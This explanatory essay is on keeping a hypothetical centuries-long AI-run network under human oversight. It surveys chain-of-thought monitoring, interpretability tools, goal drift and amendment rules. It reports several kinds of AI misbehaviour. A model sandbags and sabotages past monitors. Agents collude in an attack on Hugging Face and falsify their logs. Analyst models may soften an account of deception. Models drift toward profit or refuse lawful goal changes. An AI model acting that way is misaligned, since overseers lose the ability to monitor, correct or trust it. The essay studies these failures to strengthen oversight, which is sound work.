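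But overseers who need an interpreter usually can't check its work. Someone who reads a little French may notice a bad English translation, but someone who reads none can judge only whether the English makes sense. If the interpreter guessed at the meaning of class C, its guess would probably be sensible, and the overseers would have no reason to doubt it.

### Reading what a model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model needs these written steps for hard enough tasks, so people who read them may catch an intention to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several competing laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

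*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning by changing the rewards they use in training, or by adopting a design in which the model reasons in numbers instead of words. The paper proposes tracking legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning includes everything a reader would need to reach the answer).

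About a year later, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed.

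OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's fuller report, which covers tests with and without pressure to evade monitoring and describes a decline on the company's standard evaluations. An upgrade can evidently improve a model's behavior while making the model harder to monitor.

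Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers of the model repeatedly, so more of the work can happen between one written word and the next. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that outside researchers worried more about what might follow Astra. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that, in that case, developers might train another model to translate the reasoning into readable text. People would then depend on an interpreter within a few years, long before a system had run for 300.

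### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce its next words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn activations into ordinary sentences.

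The researchers start with three copies of the same model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second learns to describe each activation in words, and the third learns to rebuild the activation's original numbers from that description alone. Nobody knows in advance what an activation means, so the researchers can't grade the descriptions directly. Instead, they measure how closely the rebuilt numbers match the originals, and train the second and third copies until the match is close.

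Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with a known answer. The company trained a version of its Claude Haiku 3.5 model to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors had to find the motivation without seeing the training data. They succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other tools. This is a large improvement, but most attempts still failed.

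The descriptions can also be false. One referred to a white jacket that wasn't in the original text. People can catch such an error by reading the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the rate of false claims doesn't fall as training continues. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. Computation is another limit, because the tool writes hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that models process) for each activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one activation for every token of a 2-million-token log would produce 600 million tokens of explanation.

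A good round-trip score doesn't guarantee that people will understand the description correctly. The two trained copies begin as the same model and learn together, so they could come to use a word in a way that helps rebuild the numbers but misleads a human reader.

Overseers would probably find it more useful to ask questions. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. These oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Asking an oracle how sure it is may not help, because *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

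### Whether old tools work on a new model

If a network kept learning, engineers might have to rebuild the tools for examining it with every new version, and one missed rebuild could leave the office unable to examine the system. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool built for one model works on another.

One of their tools was a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests too. To transfer it to another model, the researchers ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then compared the transferred direction's effect with that of the second model's own refusal direction. If the model's own direction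 made it refuse 80 of 100 harmless requests that it would normally answer, and the transferred direction made it refuse 43, the transferred direction would have recovered 54 per cent of the effect.

That was the average recovery when they fitted the map on ordinary questions. Adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 102 per cent, so the carried direction worked slightly better than the model's own. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2 per cent. The two models' activations correspond well only in the areas that the map's prompts cover.

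The researchers also derived a score from 0 to 1 for how well the prompts cover a tool. Engineers can calculate it without labelled examples from the new model. Refusal directions that scored at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent of the effect on average, and those that scored below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent. An office could use such a score to detect when an old tool is unsafe to use on a new version.

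These results are encouraging for one upgrade. But all 11 models date from 2024 and share the same basic design, and Armstrong and colleagues didn't test more complicated tools, such as maps of the circuits inside a model. The method also requires running the same prompts through both models, so the office would have to keep the old one working, which is another use for a reference copy. The office should map directly from that copy to each new version, because if it carried a tool through 37 versions in turn and each step kept 98 per cent of the effect, only about 47 per cent would remain. Someone in year 150 would still have to know the tool's purpose to choose the right prompts.

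### Three people, six days and 1,300 transcripts

Overseers may need an interpreter even for records they can understand, because there may be too many to read. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately during a security test began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much work it took to find out what they had done.

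Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, making up more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person about 65 working years. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI analysts, which used about $400,000 worth of computing.

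Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7 per cent contained entries that agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small experiments in falsification. The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. They also traced 100 random messages back to the transcripts to estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered.

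The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An analyst also described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the case, it said the original account might have made the act sound too worrying. METR saw no evidence that either analyst had lied, but couldn't rule it out. Both were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack.

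METR was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people could investigate by hand, even though the main events had taken less than a week and the investigators could question nine OpenAI researchers. A full investigation of this kind of incident, including its causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Someone in year 190 investigating a decision from year 60 would have the transcripts but could not question anyone involved.

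### Software that people no longer read

In *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose giving up some code readability. They argue that programmers divide software into small, closed modules largely because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. An AI agent can take in millions of tokens, but it forgets them all when its working memory is cleared. Closed modules hide information the agent needs, so it may add an odd patch to get past an obstacle. A later agent, with no memory of the obstacle, may mistake the patch for an essential rule and build on it.

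Wang and colleagues propose an alternative, "Invisible Software Engineering" (Invisible SE). Agents would see the whole system, and signals in the software would guide them, much as scent trails guide ants that remember very little. The researchers illustrate this with a planned 100-year network to observe the atmospheric water balance over the Beibu Gulf. Wang has helped design the real network since 2023, but the agents and events in the example are imaginary.

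In the example, some humidity sensors begin to report faulty temperatures, and an agent has to choose where to correct them. Each program in the network has a risk score, which is higher if many other programs depend on it or if it changes often. The agent looks for a low score, so it subtracts 1.25 degrees from each reading in a program beside the sensors, where a mistake would do less damage than in the central program. In another episode, an agent tries to add slow record-keeping to a fast simulation of the air. The software calculates that the two tasks are a poor match and penalises the change, which leads the agent to find a better place for the record-keeping.

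The agent that wrote the temperature correction will soon forget it, so the software attaches a marker whose strength is

M = M₀e^(−λt)

Here M₀ is the starting strength, t is time and λ is the rate of decay. The rate depends on how much the sensor data vary, so the marker stays strong while the fault continues and fades after somebody repairs the sensors. When M is close to zero, a passing agent can delete the correction.

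Wang and colleagues give no values, so suppose M₀ is 1 and λ is 0.0231 a day once the sensors work again. The marker then halves every 30 days and falls to 0.125 after 90 days. If agents may delete a correction when its marker falls below 0.05, they can do so about 130 days after the repair.

During those 130 days, the network would subtract 1.25 degrees from readings that were already correct. A marker that halved every 7 days would shorten this period to about 30 days. But faster decay is dangerous if the fault comes and goes. Even at the slower rate, a correction for a fault that appeared only in summer would lose its marker over the winter, and an agent could delete it before the fault returned. Setting the rate well requires knowing how the sensors tend to fail.

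Wang and colleagues argue that society should accept some "epistemic offloading", which means trusting limits built into the software without understanding every line. Agents on a large climate network would have to rewrite its software constantly and couldn't wait for people to approve each change. People already struggle to check code written by AI. Ants build structures that no single ant understands, and engineers could similarly set decay rates and safety limits while agents built the software. The alternative for a century-long network is for generations of developers to pass on what they know, but some of that knowledge would be lost at each handover.

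Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the software could become "a black box to its human creators", and they propose that other AI models translate its state into approximations that people can read. They also concede that their signals are only "soft constraints", which influence agents without binding them, and that aviation or medical systems would need firm limits that researchers have yet to work out. This concession weakens their request that people trust "mathematically guaranteed boundaries". The paper reports no experiment or working system.

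Tallam asks for almost the opposite. She wants systems to preserve interpretive continuity, though she doesn't expect a later reader to be able to replay a whole event. Suppose a climate scientist in year 80 finds that gulf temperatures jumped by 1.25 degrees in year 30. She needs to know whether the air warmed or an agent deleted a correction, and she can't learn that from a marker that faded 50 years ago.

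The two aims don't have to conflict here. The marker could fade for the agents while a permanent log recorded every correction, the fault that prompted it, the date it was removed, and who set the decay rate. A century of entries might be too much for anyone to read without an interpreter, but the scientist could look up the entries for year 30 herself.

### How to check an interpreter

An office could build several interpreters and compare their answers. Suppose it builds three, each of which misreads 10 per cent of old log entries, and each entry has only two plausible meanings. If their errors are unrelated, all three will agree on about 73 per cent of entries, and only about one in 730 of those shared answers will be wrong.

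But interpreters, like the office's two review teams, can share a misconception. If that misconception causes half of each interpreter's errors, about one in 17 of their unanimous answers will be wrong. Adding interpreters with the same misconception wouldn't help, because they would misread the same entries.

Interpreters could easily share errors. If the archive held only the manual written after the office redefined class C, every interpreter trained on it would learn the later meaning. Tools that read activations may also inherit mistakes from the model they examine, since they usually begin as copies of it. In METR's investigation, asking the same model for a second opinion did not correct the first.

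The office should therefore use interpreters from different organisations, with different designs and training data. It could also store old ones. An interpreter from year 60, trained before the redefinition, would still use "class C" as people did then. It would have no information about later changes and would have other faults, but a modern interpreter would be unlikely to share all of them.

Questions with known answers can expose an error that every interpreter makes. The office could use the 50 log entries that overseers explained and sealed in year 60, or hide a motivation in a test copy of the network, as Anthropic did with its model. Fifty questions are too few for much confidence, because an interpreter that misread 3 per cent of entries would still have about a 22 per cent chance of getting all 50 right. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent, the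 office would need about 300 correct answers in a row on randomly chosen entries.

An interpreter might also behave differently if it realised it was being tested. Anthropic's tool found signs that Claude suspected a test on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The figures depend on the tool's descriptions, which can be wrong, but they are a good reason to mix test questions into everyday work.

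Predictions have the advantage that overseers can check them against events at sea, which don't depend on any interpreter's training data. If two interpreters explain the network's behaviour differently, overseers can ask each to predict what will happen next, then compare the predictions with what happens. They can test claims about the past in the same way. An interpreter that takes class C to mean storm damage should predict that repair bills for class C stations rose after storms. Overseers could then check that prediction against a box of bills that no interpreter had seen.

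These checks would not catch every mistake. An interpreter could be right about pumps for a century and wrong about what the network would do in an emergency that had never happened. Heidari and Mohseni call a scientific finding "verified" if people have checked that it is correct, and "understood" only if people can also explain it and argue about it. An office could mark each of its interpreters' claims as unchecked, verified or understood, and work hardest to understand those where a mistake would be harmful or hard to reverse.

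Heidari and Mohseni also advise researchers to interpret their results before they ask an AI, because seeing its answer first influences their own. Overseers could likewise read a few dozen randomly chosen raw log entries each year before seeing the interpreters' readings, then investigate every disagreement. The sample would cover only a tiny part of the records, but overseers would keep some practice at reading them. The office should choose some of these readers from people who have never used its interpreters, because overseers who learned the meaning of class C from an interpreter would repeat its mistake.

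## Can the system's purpose be preserved exactly, and who may change it?

When interpreters disagree about what the network should do, overseers will want to consult the builders' statement of its purpose. Suppose the builders wrote in year 0 that the network must warn the towns on the gulf of dangerous floods. An office could keep that sentence intact for 300 years fairly easily. It would be harder to keep the network working towards what the sentence meant, and people may disagree about who has the right to replace the sentence.

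*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI-run institutions could pursue a very detailed goal of almost any kind for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The goal could be to enforce a ban on certain weapons, for example, or to always do what a particular group of people would have wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that this would be feasible with enough investment, but not that it is likely.

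### Which steps assume that alignment is solved

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for advanced AI. Two of the argument's four steps depend on alignment.

| Step | How an institution would do it | Does it assume aligned AI? | How sure Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving information | Error correction, and copies in many places | No | It seems solid |
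| Aligning the AI systems | Long study and testing | No, this step has to produce it | Probably solvable with enough time and effort |
| Preventing value drift | Resets, supervision, repeated tests and votes | Yes, because a reset is useful only if the earlier version had the right goals | More likely than not to work |
| Preventing disruption | Loyal AI systems that watch for threats and stop them | Yes | It seems solid, given the earlier steps |

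Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment. The AI systems could be about as capable as people, rather than far more so. A dominant institution could also ban rival AI systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own. The AI's values needn't match its makers' perfectly, because a group might rather hand control once to an AI that mostly shared its values than rely on a long series of imperfect handovers between human generations. But the three expect misaligned AI to end up in charge if people fail to solve alignment in time.

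The last step does not apply well to an oversight office. It assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and the overseers of a seabed network would have neither. A government could cut their budget or pull up their cable. The argument deals with outside interference by assuming dominance, but for these overseers interference would be one of the main dangers, even over three hundred years instead of a million.

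### Five copies for a thousand years

Storing the purpose is the easiest step to quantify. Suppose the office keeps five copies in different countries. Each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, and staff replace lost copies at the end of the year. The chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. The chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 years is about one in 10 million.

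Much of this safety comes from replacing lost copies every year. If staff replaced them only every ten years, the chance of losing all five within 1,000 years would rise to about one in 1,250. If staff never replaced any, the chance of losing all five within 300 years would be 78 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that a war, a court order or a faulty update sent to every site destroys all five at once. The chance of losing everything within 1,000 years is then about 63 per cent, more than six million times the earlier figure. Over a 300-year mission it is about 26 per cent. A sixth copy of the same kind would reduce the independent risk a hundredfold but leave the shared risk unchanged. The office would do better to make the copies less alike, for example by using different software and keeping one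 copy permanently offline under another government.

Spare copies protect against losing a whole file, and error correction can repair small changes inside one. The simplest method stores each bit, a single 0 or 1, several times and takes the majority. If each stored bit has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping before the next check, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. More efficient codes can make errors in a long message as rare as needed while lengthening the message by only a fixed proportion.

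Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by repeating each part on separate hardware and passing on the most common result. A calculation of *w* steps then takes roughly *w* log *w* steps, which is practical even for very long calculations. All these methods assume that errors are independent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that a meteor hitting a computer would damage all its bits together, and that no error-correcting code stored inside that computer could help.

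The objection that no finite amount of redundancy lasts for ever is correct. However many copies exist, there is a small chance each year of losing them all, and over unlimited time that adds up to near certainty. If the yearly chance is one in 10 billion, the total chance of loss reaches 50 per cent after about 7 billion years, roughly when astronomers expect the Sun to consume the Earth. This matters for a purpose meant to last trillions of years, but hardly for a 300-year mission, where a careless update is a much more likely cause of loss.

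### How goals can shift while the file stays the same

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models don't store their goals separately from what they learn. Their values come mostly from the human texts they learned from, which express too many different goals and perspectives for a single utility function to capture. The paper treats this variety as a strength because it keeps intelligence adaptable. Its argument is theoretical, but if it is right, engineers couldn't simply copy a present-day model's purpose into a file for the office to protect.

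Even a purpose stored in a separate file would have to refer to things in the world. The network's purpose mentions towns and floods, so its behavior depends on what the network counts as a town or a flood. If those concepts change as the network learns, its goal changes too, even though the file stays the same. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this kind of drift may be especially hard to handle.

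In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured a short-term kind of drift, in which an AI agent moves away from its instructions during a single task. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. News stories and emails from unhappy stakeholders then put pressure on the models to pursue profit instead, but never ordered a change of goal. All four models drifted to some degree, though the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

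Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They scored drift at each step as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / B

Here S is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and B is the total budget. The score runs from 0 for no drift to 1 for complete drift. A fund with 70 per cent in stocks that fit the goal and 30 per cent in stocks that conflict with it scores 0.3.

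The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps, even under pressure. The researchers then gave them the record of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted, and asked them to take over for the next ten steps. This time, many drifted too. Of the seven or so models and variants tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently avoided drift across the fund experiments. Some of the others correctly identified the goal but still failed to pursue it. In one version of the test, they put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held.

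These simulations covered a few dozen decisions, usually with ten runs per setting, and stronger models have appeared since. We can't infer from them how goals would change over decades of learning, but they show that a model with no history of its own can pick up a fault by reading its predecessor's record. This is a problem for anyone who plans to restart an original version and ask for its opinion.

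### Restarting the original version

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting AI systems to a well-tested state as often as their work allows. The network could reset the program that classifies sensor readings every night, because classifying today's readings takes little memory of last week's. It couldn't do this with the program that plans repairs, which needs its memory of what it replaced in year 90. A version with less experience could supervise that program instead. The supervisor might not be able to evaluate every repair, but it could block a clearly dangerous one.

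Long-lived systems also need supervision because the effects of long experience are hard to test. Testers can put a copy through thousands of short emergencies, but they can't easily simulate 50 years at sea. A system could therefore pass every test and still behave badly after an experience that nobody could test.

For difficult or high-stakes decisions, the office could start up a reference copy and brief it. The information it receives first could influence its answer, so the office should start several copies and give each a different summary, with the arguments in a different order. If the verdicts changed with the order, the office would know not to rely on any one of them. The copies could also advise on how to brief the others.

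The copies could then vote. If each of five copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of judging wrongly, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But like review teams and interpreters, the copies could all make the same mistake, for example because the briefing misled them, and a vote wouldn't correct it.

The results from Menon and colleagues suggest one way to reduce shared mistakes. The office could give some copies the raw measurements but hide the running network's past decisions, so that the copies couldn't imitate them. Those copies might miss a good reason for an odd decision, so other copies should see the full record. Overseers could then investigate the points on which the two groups disagreed.

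Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say it would be seriously wrong to stop and restart human minds in this way, and that AI systems might also have interests that count morally. They think it may be possible to design systems that wouldn't be harmed by resets.

### Asking a copy from year 0 about the world of year 200

Suppose that by year 200 the people of the gulf have moved to floating platforms offshore, where the danger is strong currents rather than rising water. The network now forecasts currents instead of floods. Has its purpose drifted?

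A reference copy with no briefing would answer yes, because its instructions mention floods and towns. If told about the platforms, it might change its answer, but only if it also had the information that the builders wanted flood warnings to save lives. If they had also wanted a continuous record of floods for science, and had never said which mattered more, the copies could disagree forever. The builders hadn't considered the question, so no stored version of their wishes would contain the answer.

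Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss the same difficulty and accept that what counts as drift depends on the goal. They suggest three signs of drift. The system might plainly contradict its original values. An earlier version, given a short but faithful summary of the system's current goals, might conclude with confidence that the system had broken a rule. Or the system's judgement might depend on something that, by its own account, shouldn't matter, such as the order of the arguments.

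The second sign is less reliable than it sounds, because a true summary can leave out facts that matter. "The network no longer forecasts floods" is true, but it would trigger a false alarm from a copy that had no information about the platforms. Someone has to decide which facts a faithful summary must include, and the copy can't do this alone because it has no record of what has changed.

When copies can't agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that is safe but not the best, such as forecasting both floods and currents. It could also stop its systems from considering questions that destabilize them. In the extreme, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say, it could halt progress in philosophy, or stop all technological and social change, so that the old goals never had to be applied to an unfamiliar case. An oversight office couldn't stop people from moving to platforms, and preserving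 the old goals would be a terrible reason to try.

A reference copy still has a big advantage over a written text, because people can restart it and ask it questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that religions and political institutions can last for centuries partly because people can copy their scriptures and constitutions unchanged. But nobody can now find out what the writers of the Bible would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) compares restarting an original AI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

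The people of year 200 would still have to understand the ghosts. A copy from year 0 would use "town" and "class C" as its builders did, and overseers affected by understanding drift might misread its answers without noticing. They could at least ask the copy what it meant, which they couldn't do with a text. But if they stopped asking and just obeyed, the machine would keep the original purpose when nobody alive understood it or could judge whether it was still worth pursuing.

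### May the builders bind later generations?

Even if the copy is right about what the builders wanted, people in year 200 may want something else. But there are good reasons not to let them change the purpose too easily. Families may have built homes on low ground because they trusted the network's warnings. A careless or corrupt office could quickly do great harm by changing the purpose, and some protections, such as basic rights, are worth much less if any government can remove them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good for an institution to resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

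Preserving the system's purpose exactly would also preserve any mistakes its builders made. Sahoo argues that any statement of human values is incomplete when written, so goals fixed in an AI system in 2026 would outlast the moral understanding behind them. This argument doesn't depend on the unreliable simulation in the same paper. MacAskill adds that moral progress may come partly from new generations replacing old ones, as Max Planck thought happened in science. If so, a machine that ran indefinitely with fixed goals would remove one source of that progress.

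In MacAskill's terms, an event causes persistent path-dependence if it could easily have gone differently, its consequences last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably make the future better or worse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly argue that such stability is feasible, but MacAskill thinks events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to produce it. He isn't certain, and much of his case depends on AGI arriving soon and speeding up technological progress enormously.

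MacAskill also explains how a temporary hold on power could become permanent. A government that was secure for 10 years might use those years to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Five such periods would total 310 years, longer than our whole mission, though nobody had planned that far ahead at the start. An oversight office could do something similar on a small scale if each group of overseers made its own decisions slightly harder to reverse. MacAskill points out that people in this position may keep the ability to change course and never use it, so a right to amend the purpose doesn't guarantee that anyone will amend it.

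In a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson asked whether one generation may bind another. He answered no, because "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the earth but can't control it after death. He argued that if two French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled the entire rent of France, the living wouldn't have to hand the country over to the lenders.

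Jefferson used a table of deaths to calculate that half of all people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time, because most of the adults who had agreed to it would be gone. By that rule, a system with a 300-year mission would need to have its purpose approved again 15 times.

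Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was a great one but wouldn't work in practice. A government that expired on a fixed date might leave a period with no government, and frequent revision would encourage factions and weaken people's respect for old institutions. He also disputed the principle, arguing that the dead leave improvements as well as debts, and that the living owe something for the improvements they benefit from. He added that people can consent to an old law by not objecting to it.

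Most later commentators have also found Jefferson's plan impractical, according to a Coursera course description. The legal scholar Ilan Wurman discusses the exchange in the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, which treats the Constitution as one of the improvements that bind the people who benefit from them.

Madison's principle supports the seabed network better than the probe. The towns receive warnings every year, so they have a reason to respect the builders' wishes and pay for the office. But Madison also thought the living shouldn't owe more than they had received. People in year 150 would pay to oversee a probe whose first reports from Alpha Centauri wouldn't reach Earth until about year 296, and they would have received little from the builders in return.

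His idea of silent consent is harder to apply to either system. If nobody in year 200 objects to the network's purpose, that may be because people agree with it or because they no longer know what it is. Their silence is weak evidence of consent if they can no longer understand what they would be consenting to.

### How overseers could misuse an amendment rule

Suppose the gulf has had no serious flood for 80 years and the towns are still on the shore. The overseers have come to believe that the network exists to collect climate data, and that flood warnings are an old extra that wastes power. They are well-meaning and competent, and they want to remove the warnings from the network's purpose.

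If a simple majority of overseers can amend the purpose, any majority that wants to change it can do so at the next meeting. A supermajority rule, which Madison noted a constitution could adopt, makes it harder to change the purpose, but also harder to correct a mistake. The table shows both effects for an office of 16 overseers, on the assumption that each votes according to their own understanding of the system and that their misunderstandings are independent.

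| Chance that each overseer misunderstands | Votes needed | Harmful amendment passes | Needed correction passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 of 16 | 2.6% | 93% |
| 30% | 11 of 16 | 0.2% | 66% |
| 60% | 9 of 16 | 72% | 14% |
| 60% | 11 of 16 | 33% | 2% |

While most overseers understand the network, the higher threshold protects strongly against a bad amendment, but it also blocks some corrections. Once most of them misunderstand it, a bad amendment still passes a third of the time under the higher threshold, and a later group will almost never undo it. It is also optimistic to assume that overseers make mistakes independently. Those who learned from the same teachers might all misunderstand the network, and then even a unanimity rule wouldn't stop a bad amendment.

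With expiry dates, they could let the flood warnings lapse after 19 years without passing anything, and few people would notice. Overseers who didn't understand the purpose could also renew it by copying the old text, which would look like consent. A system might also lose its purpose by accident. If each of the 15 renewals had a 98 per cent chance of happening on time, there would be a 26 per cent chance of at least one lapse during the mission, perhaps while a probe was braking.

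The builders could avoid lapses by keeping the old purpose in force until people vote to change it. Jefferson rejected this as a substitute for automatic expiry, because bribery, factions and unequal representation can prevent a majority from repealing a law it dislikes. Madison countered that the same obstacles could also prevent people from renewing a law they need. Madison's argument is more convincing for a machine that keeps people safe, because letting a bad purpose continue for a few extra years will usually do less harm than leaving the machine suddenly without one, unless the purpose itself is dangerous.

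Jefferson's expiry date would be more useful for amendments than for the purpose. A majority could make an urgent change that lapsed after eight years unless a new set of overseers and an outside body both confirmed it. If the overseers removed the flood warnings, the warnings would return by default, and somebody would have to argue again for removing them. The outside body matters because the new overseers might have inherited the old mistake. The rule couldn't help with a change whose effects nobody can undo.

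None of these rules would stop overseers from changing the system's purpose by redefining its words. Overseers who couldn't get 11 votes to abolish flood warnings could rule that a "dangerous" flood is one more than six metres high, and the network would stop warning people about lower floods even though its written purpose hadn't changed. The office should therefore treat the definitions of important words as part of the purpose and require the same vote to change them.

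The overseers shouldn't have the final vote on the purpose. Jefferson argued that the right to change laws belongs to the living as a whole, and the 16 specialists aren't the people who would drown in a flood. An elected body from the towns would have a much better claim, although its members might understand the network even less. The law could require the office to explain each proposed amendment to that body and attach a reference copy's opinion. The office shouldn't decide who understands enough to vote, because it could then write a test that its critics would fail.

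The system also has to accept the change. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The researchers also warn that agents that resist drift may be harder to correct. A network trained to ignore attempts to change its purpose might also ignore those made by the rightful authority.

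Builders would have to specify whose amendments the system should accept, and that instruction can go out of date like any other. If it named a provincial assembly that no longer existed in year 200, the network might accept amendments from nobody, or from whoever had taken over the assembly's name. After each lawful amendment, the office should make a new reference copy and keep the earlier ones with a record of the vote. Otherwise every lawful change would show up as drift from the year 0 copy, and overseers would learn to ignore the comparison.
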